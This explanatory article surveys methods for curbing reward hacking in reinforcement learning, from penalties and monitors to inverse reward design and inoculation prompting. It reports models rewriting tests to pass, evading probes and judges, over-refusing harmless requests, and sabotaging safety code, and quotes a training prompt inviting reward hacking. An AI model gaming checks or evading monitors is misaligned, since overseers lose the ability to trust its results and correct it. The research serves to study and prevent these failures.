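$$\text{score} = R - \lambda C ,$$

where $R$ is the ordinary reward, $C$ is the amount of exploiting that a detector finds, and $\lambda$ is the weight the designers chose. They usually have to guess it, and too high a guess can make a system overcautious, like the simulated runner that lost points for falling.

With a Lagrange multiplier, which some robotics researchers use to enforce limits, the designers instead choose a limit $d$ on the average amount of exploiting, and the algorithm adjusts $\lambda$ after each round of training:

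$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(\bar{C} - d)\bigr) .$$

Here $\bar{C}$ is the average from the latest round and $\alpha$ sets how fast $\lambda$ changes. Suppose the limit is 2% of attempts and $\alpha = 5$. If the detector flags 10% of attempts, $\lambda$ rises by 0.4, and it keeps rising each round until the share drops to 2%. If the share drops to 1%, $\lambda$ falls by 0.05 a round.

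Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compared the two kinds of penalty on language models trained for high scores from a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer. These language models may learn to pad their answers or refuse harmless requests because the reward model overrates both. The team used known examples of these exploits to find which features earned undeserved reward, then retrained the models with a deduction for those features. In a test with a known true score, a fixed penalty raised that score from 3.52 to 4.38 and a multiplier raised it to 4.35. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2% and 8.8% respectively. The multiplier did about as well, and its main advantage is that nobody has to find the fixed penalty's weight.

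However, a multiplier limits what the detector flags, which may include honest work. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts and the limit is 2%. Even a system that never exploits anything then breaks the limit, and $\lambda$ keeps rising until the system abandons the honest solutions that set off the detector. A limit above 5% avoids this but allows some real exploits. A fixed penalty also applies to false alarms, but the deduction for each one doesn't grow.

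### Fewer exploits, and sometimes fewer solutions

*Countdown-Code*, from March 2026, measured how several remedies affect honest work. Its task gives a language model a few numbers to combine with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. The model returns two files, one with its solution and one with the test. It can pass by solving the problem, by rewriting the test to accept anything, or by changing the target to a number it can reach. The researchers could check the arithmetic, so they always knew which attempts were real solutions.

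They first trained models on 15,599 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, passed by cheating. After reinforcement learning, one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheated on more than 96% of problems. The researchers then repeated its training with different remedies. Their penalty changed the reward to

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the attempt passes the test and solves the problem,} \\ 1-p & \text{if it passes without solving the problem,} \\ 0 & \text{if it fails the test,} \end{cases}$$

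with $p$ set to 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75.

| Remedy | Exploits | Problems really solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mild warning in the prompt | Below 20% | Settled near 40% |
| Stern warning in the prompt | Below 20% | Fell to zero |
| Prompt that permits the exploit during training | Below 20% | Fell early, then partly recovered |
| Penalty | Below 20%, lower with larger penalties | Recovered and kept improving |
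| Cheating examples removed before training | Near zero | About 78%, the highest |

The stern warning forbade "any tricks to bypass the math checks". Both warnings suppressed exploits faster than the penalties did, but the model given the stern warning also stopped solving problems. A team that watched only the exploit rate might have missed this and preferred the warnings.

A penalty below 1 still leaves the exploit with a positive reward. With $p = 0.25$, cheating earns 0.75, so it has a higher expected reward than honest work on any problem that the model solves less than three quarters of the time. With $p = 0.75$, that is true only of problems it solves less than a quarter of the time. This fits the finding that larger penalties worked better. Larger penalties also reduced cheating more on other programming problems. As the penalty rose, the share of cheating among programs that passed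 the visible tests fell from 38% to 15% on one benchmark and from 14% to 3% on another.

The formula never penalises a correct answer, because it takes the true result into account. *Countdown-Code* points out that simply comparing the files before and after would catch the same exploits, since they all involve tampering with a file. But the comparison would also flag a correct answer if the model had changed a comment in the test file, and the reported experiment couldn't have shown this kind of false rejection.

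Removing the cheating examples rejects no solutions, but it helps only if the exploit comes from those examples. Two of eight models trained by reinforcement learning without any examples found an exploit on their own.

### When the detector makes mistakes

Most teams can't check the true result of every attempt and have to rely on a fallible detector. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied this situation in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* by training Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medium and hard programming problems. A program earned 3 points for passing the tests and half a point for compiling. The model could also get the 3 points by writing its own version of the function that runs the tests. Without a detector, the model ended up exploiting this in all ten training runs.

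The team tried two realistic detectors, a probe and a judge. The probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers inside the model as it writes, and the judge is a much larger language model that reads the finished program. The team penalised every flagged program, but the model still learned the exploit in most runs. Compared with before training, models trained against the judge were only slightly better at real programming, and those trained against the probe were slightly worse.

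Inaccuracy alone doesn't explain this. Wong and colleagues also built artificial detectors that took the correct verdict and flipped it at random. Those that were right 70% or 90% of the time did at least as well as real detectors whose accuracy before training was the same or higher.

When errors are random, it is easy to calculate when honest work pays. Let $a$ be the detector's accuracy, $q$ the share of problems that the model solves when it tries honestly, and $w$ the penalty as a multiple of the reward for passing. In units of that reward, and leaving out the half point that both kinds of program can earn, exploiting earns $1 - wa$ on average and honest work earns $q - w(1-a)$. Honest work therefore pays better if

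$$a > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1-q}{2w} .$$

Wong and colleagues put $q$ at about 35% around the time exploiting began to rise sharply. With $w = 1$, the detector must then be right more than 82.5% of the time. If the model could solve 60% of the problems, that threshold would fall to 70%, so easier problems should make a weak detector more useful. In the experiments, easier problems helped even without a detector, and only 60% of runs on the easiest set learned the exploit.

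Doubling the penalty lowers the required accuracy to about 66% if the detector errs at random. Real detectors' errors follow patterns, and training can find them. In training against the judge, the share of exploits with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Each of these features only weakly predicted whether the judge would be fooled, so they probably account for only a small part of how exploits got past it. In training against the probe, the model first learned exploits that the probe had always missed. Later, the model's internal representations shifted so that the probe missed more exploits.

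Heavier penalties suppressed exploits better but also worsened this evasion, a more deliberate version of what happened in Google's accidental run. In the harshest setup, where a double-weight penalty grew with the detector's score, 40% of runs degenerated until the model wrote only wrong programs. Light penalties were no better, since the model learned and used the exploit despite them.

*Steering RL Training*, a 2025 study by the same researchers, had been more encouraging. A penalty based on a perfect detector eliminated the exploit, and the model became better at real programming than one trained without the loophole. A penalty based on a probe also prevented the exploit in every run. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a 2026 conference paper on the same model, reports that the best methods matched training without the loophole.

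The 2025 study had only three runs of each kind, and they were half as long as those in the newer study. Its probe had also learned from examples of this exploit, whereas the newer study's standard probe had learned from other kinds of data. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on exploits from three of their own runs, it prevented the exploit completely when they repeated those runs. It also suppressed exploiting in seven new runs, although there the model's representations shifted to evade it. So a probe can work well if the designers already have examples of the exploit, but to get them they must have let it happen in at least one run.

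Another option is to leave flagged programs out of training instead of penalising them. When a probe did the flagging, this stopped the shift in the model's representations but not the exploits that the probe had missed from the start. In the 2025 study, exploits gradually rose to 0.9% under this method even with a perfect detector, because correct programs that also replaced the test function stayed in the training data and reinforced that behaviour.

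Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to two more tasks, using more sensitive detectors, easier problems and a stronger judge. In a medical task, the judge reduced the model's agreement with patients' wrong diagnoses by 23 percentage points without hurting its performance. In a task of writing short biographies, the judge reduced invented facts about as much as training without the incentive did, but a probe barely helped. Across all their experiments, they found no method that fully removed exploits without reducing performance.

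### Treating the written reward as evidence

A penalty works only on detectable exploits. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a method for situations the designers didn't anticipate. The robot treats its written reward as evidence of what they wanted, instead of as the goal itself.

In their example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target, and considers only maps where the ground is grass or dirt. The robot later comes to lava. The reward doesn't properly account for lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive straight through.

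Suppose the true value of a route is $w^{\top}\phi$, where $\phi$ counts how much of each kind of ground the route covers and $w$ holds the value of each kind. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour on the maps they had in mind. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average counts when a robot follows the written reward on those maps. The probability that the true values are $w$ is then

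$$P(w \mid \text{written reward}) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\; P(w) ,$$

where $P(w)$ is the probability before seeing the reward and $\beta$ reflects how good the designer is at writing rewards. $Z(w)$ adjusts for how well other possible rewards would have done.

The designer's maps had no lava, so the lava entry in $\tilde\phi$ is zero and the value of lava does not affect the calculation. The number the written reward gives for lava therefore carries no information. The robot considers a range of values, plans for the worst of them and drives around the lava.

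In simulated tests, robots that used this method entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward, even when they had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. Both groups did worse when they first sorted everything they sensed into the known kinds of ground. Robots that followed the written reward could then mistake lava for the target. Robots that used the new method found it harder to work out which rewards fitted the designer's maps and how uncertain to be about those rewards.

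The method also rejects good things because they are new. Suppose an unfamiliar kind of ground could be worth $-10$, 0 or $+10$ per square. The worst case is $-10$ whether the ground is lava or gold, so the robot drives round both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point about "a giant pot of gold", and suggest that the robot could ask the designer about such cases. That would save many good solutions, as long as the robot doesn't come across new things faster than people can answer.

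### Learning a rule from several patches

A series of patches is also evidence about the designers' aims. In 2017 Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, suggested that a system could learn the general rule behind its patches. He imagined a cleaning robot that rushes its work and breaks a white vase. The designers forbid breaking white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and when they forbid that, it breaks a red one, which they also forbid. Ideally the robot would work out from the three patches that it should leave all vases intact.

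The trouble is that the same three patches fit several rules:

| What the robot might break | "Never break a white, blue or red vase" | "Never break a vase" | "Never break anything" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A white, blue or red vase | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A green vase | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Ice on the front steps | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

A robot that learns the narrow rule will still break a green vase, while one that learns the broad rule will leave the ice on the steps. Leaving the ice is a false rejection, even though no designer wrote a rule against removing it.

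Adding more patches can't correct the broad rule, because each patch is an example of something forbidden. It can show that a rule forbids too little, but never that it forbids too much. Even the rule "do nothing" fits every possible list of patches. To rule out the broad rule, the designers have to approve an example of breaking something, much as Zeng's team checked each patch against known valid solutions.

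The three patches also fit the rule "never break a vase where somebody will find the pieces". The designers patch only the breakages they notice, so their list has no evidence against this rule. Armstrong similarly worried that a system might just learn to manipulate the people who write the patches. Armstrong presented the proposal as a question for research, without an experiment, and left open how many patches a system would need and how varied they would have to be.

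### Staying close to a trusted policy

Designers can also limit how far training moves a system from a policy they already trust, $\pi_0$. They choose the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) - \lambda\, D(\pi, \pi_0) ,$$

where $J(\pi)$ is its expected score and $D$ measures how differently the two policies behave. For language models, $D$ is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is large when the new model often gives responses that the trusted one would rarely give.

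This penalty needs no detector, but it applies to improvements as well as exploits. Suppose the trusted policy scores 10, a better legitimate one scores 20 at a distance of 2, and an exploit scores 50 at a distance of 4. The legitimate policy beats the trusted one only if $\lambda$ is below 5 and beats the exploit only if $\lambda$ is above 15, so no value works. If the exploit were at a distance of 10, any $\lambda$ between 3.75 and 5 would work. The method works best when exploits are much farther from the trusted policy than the best legitimate solutions are. It would have been poorly suited to finding the elbow walk of Cully's robot, which is about as far from ordinary walking as any exploit.

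Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, checked how often a suitable $\lambda$ exists in four small grid games. For each game, they trained ten sets of policies and tried two distance measures and two ways of turning the agents' estimates into policies. In one game, no $\lambda$ ever worked. In the most favourable, a suitable value existed for between 40% and 100% of the sets. They compared finished policies and didn't train new ones with the penalty, but if no $\lambda$ ranks the good policy first, training with that objective shouldn't be expected to settle on it.

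A penalty for distance modestly benefits language models. In the test where Beigi and colleagues knew the true score, it raised that score from 3.52 to 3.78, while the penalty aimed at particular features raised it to 4.38.

Opryshko and colleagues propose a way to avoid measuring distance. Their algorithm considers what an agent would learn from each new experience before letting it learn:

1. The agent takes an action, and the algorithm compares the reward with a prediction based on earlier experience. If they are close, the agent learns from the experience as usual.
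2. If they differ, the algorithm trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without.
3. It estimates how well each copy would do, using the agent's current idea of what is worth doing.
4. It keeps the experience if the copy that learned from it does at least as well as the other. Otherwise it discards the experience and starts a new episode.

In one of the games, the goal is to move a box up. A cell at the bottom wrongly gives 5 points whenever the agent presses it, so an ordinary agent learns to keep pressing it, which moves the box down. The new algorithm had already learned from a version without the bonus that moving the box up is valuable. The copy that learned from the bonus therefore looked worse, and the algorithm discarded that experience.

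In another version of the game, collecting the bonus didn't interfere with moving the box up, and the algorithm kept every such experience. A ban on pressing the cell would have rejected them all. Discarding every surprising reward was also too strict. When the team tried that in the original game, the agent lost useful information and never reached the best performance.

If the algorithm's estimates are never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, it can't reject an experience that would improve the agent's true performance by more than $2\varepsilon$, or accept one that would worsen it by more than $2\varepsilon$. This is because, at worst, it underrates one copy by $\varepsilon$ and overrates the other by $\varepsilon$. The guarantee applies to one decision at a time, so many small losses could still add up, and $\varepsilon$ is usually unknown.

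Across the four games and three simulated robots, the agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. But in five of these seven tasks, an agent that kept using the reward model it had learned at the start did equally well. On the robots, the full algorithm took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as ordinary training.

The algorithm also needs initial experience that contains no exploits. Without such experience, it did no better than ordinary training. For the games, the researchers collected this experience in versions with the exploit removed, which is possible only if they know what the exploit is. For the robots, random movements were enough because they rarely triggered the exploit. If the early experience does reward an exploit, the algorithm will preserve it. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing agent that repeatedly collected boosts instead of following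 the course.

### Permitting the exploit during training

Inoculation prompting lets a model use exploits in training but is meant to stop the habit from spreading. During training, the designers tell the model in its prompt that exploits are allowed, or even wanted. One prompt in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reads "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity", with the explanation that this will help researchers find weaknesses in their tests. The designers remove the instruction before anyone uses the model.

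*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) argues that a prompt permitting the exploit ties it to a situation that won't come up in ordinary use. A model rewarded for cheating against its instructions may learn to ignore what people want more generally, whereas a model with permission to cheat is only doing what the prompt asked.

Anthropic tested this in research published in November 2025. Its models had learned to exploit programming tests and then misbehaved elsewhere, for example by cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging safety code. According to *Steering RL Training*, inoculation prompting prevented this wider misbehaviour. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) notes that Anthropic has since used the technique to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

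Anthropic's result was about whether exploiting leads to other misbehaviour, not whether the model stops exploiting once the permission is gone. The evidence on the second question is mixed. In *Countdown-Code*, two models used the exploit on nearly every problem during training, then almost never did so without the prompt that permitted it. But the training also led to the loss of real solutions shown in the table above, as one would expect, since a model that cheats on nearly every problem gets little practice at solving them.

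*Steering RL Training* found only modest protection against the exploit. The protection varied a lot between runs and came with some loss of programming ability. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), models trained with inoculation still exploited coding tasks 23% to 45% of the time, depending on the prompt. A model trained without inoculation did so 49.8% of the time under its training prompt. The margins of error were 10 to 17 percentage points, so the differences between prompts are uncertain.

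A user can also restore the permission by accident. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites research in which statements worded like the training prompt brought back the misbehaviour, even when they meant the opposite. Telling a model not to exploit the tests might therefore trigger the behaviour that the training prompt was meant to contain.

### What each method needs to know

| Method | What the designers need | Good solutions it can lose |
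|---|---|---|
| Fixed or adjustable penalty | A detector for every attempt | Those that the detector wrongly flags |
| Removing cheating examples | The true score, once for each example | None directly |
| Inverse reward design | The conditions they had in mind, and a range of plausible rewards | Those that involve anything unfamiliar |
| Learning from patches | Examples of exploits and of approved solutions | Those that an overly broad rule covers |
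| Staying near a trusted policy | A trusted policy | Those that behave very differently from it |
| Modification-Considering Value Learning | Early experience without exploits | Those that its estimates underrate |
| Inoculation prompting | A prompt that covers the exploit | Those the model never practises |

Designers who can compute the true score of every attempt can use it as the reward. The penalty in *Countdown-Code* is equivalent to this when $p = 1$. Computing every true score is usually impractical, so *Countdown-Code* recommends checking the training examples once before training where feasible, and otherwise penalising exploits during training.
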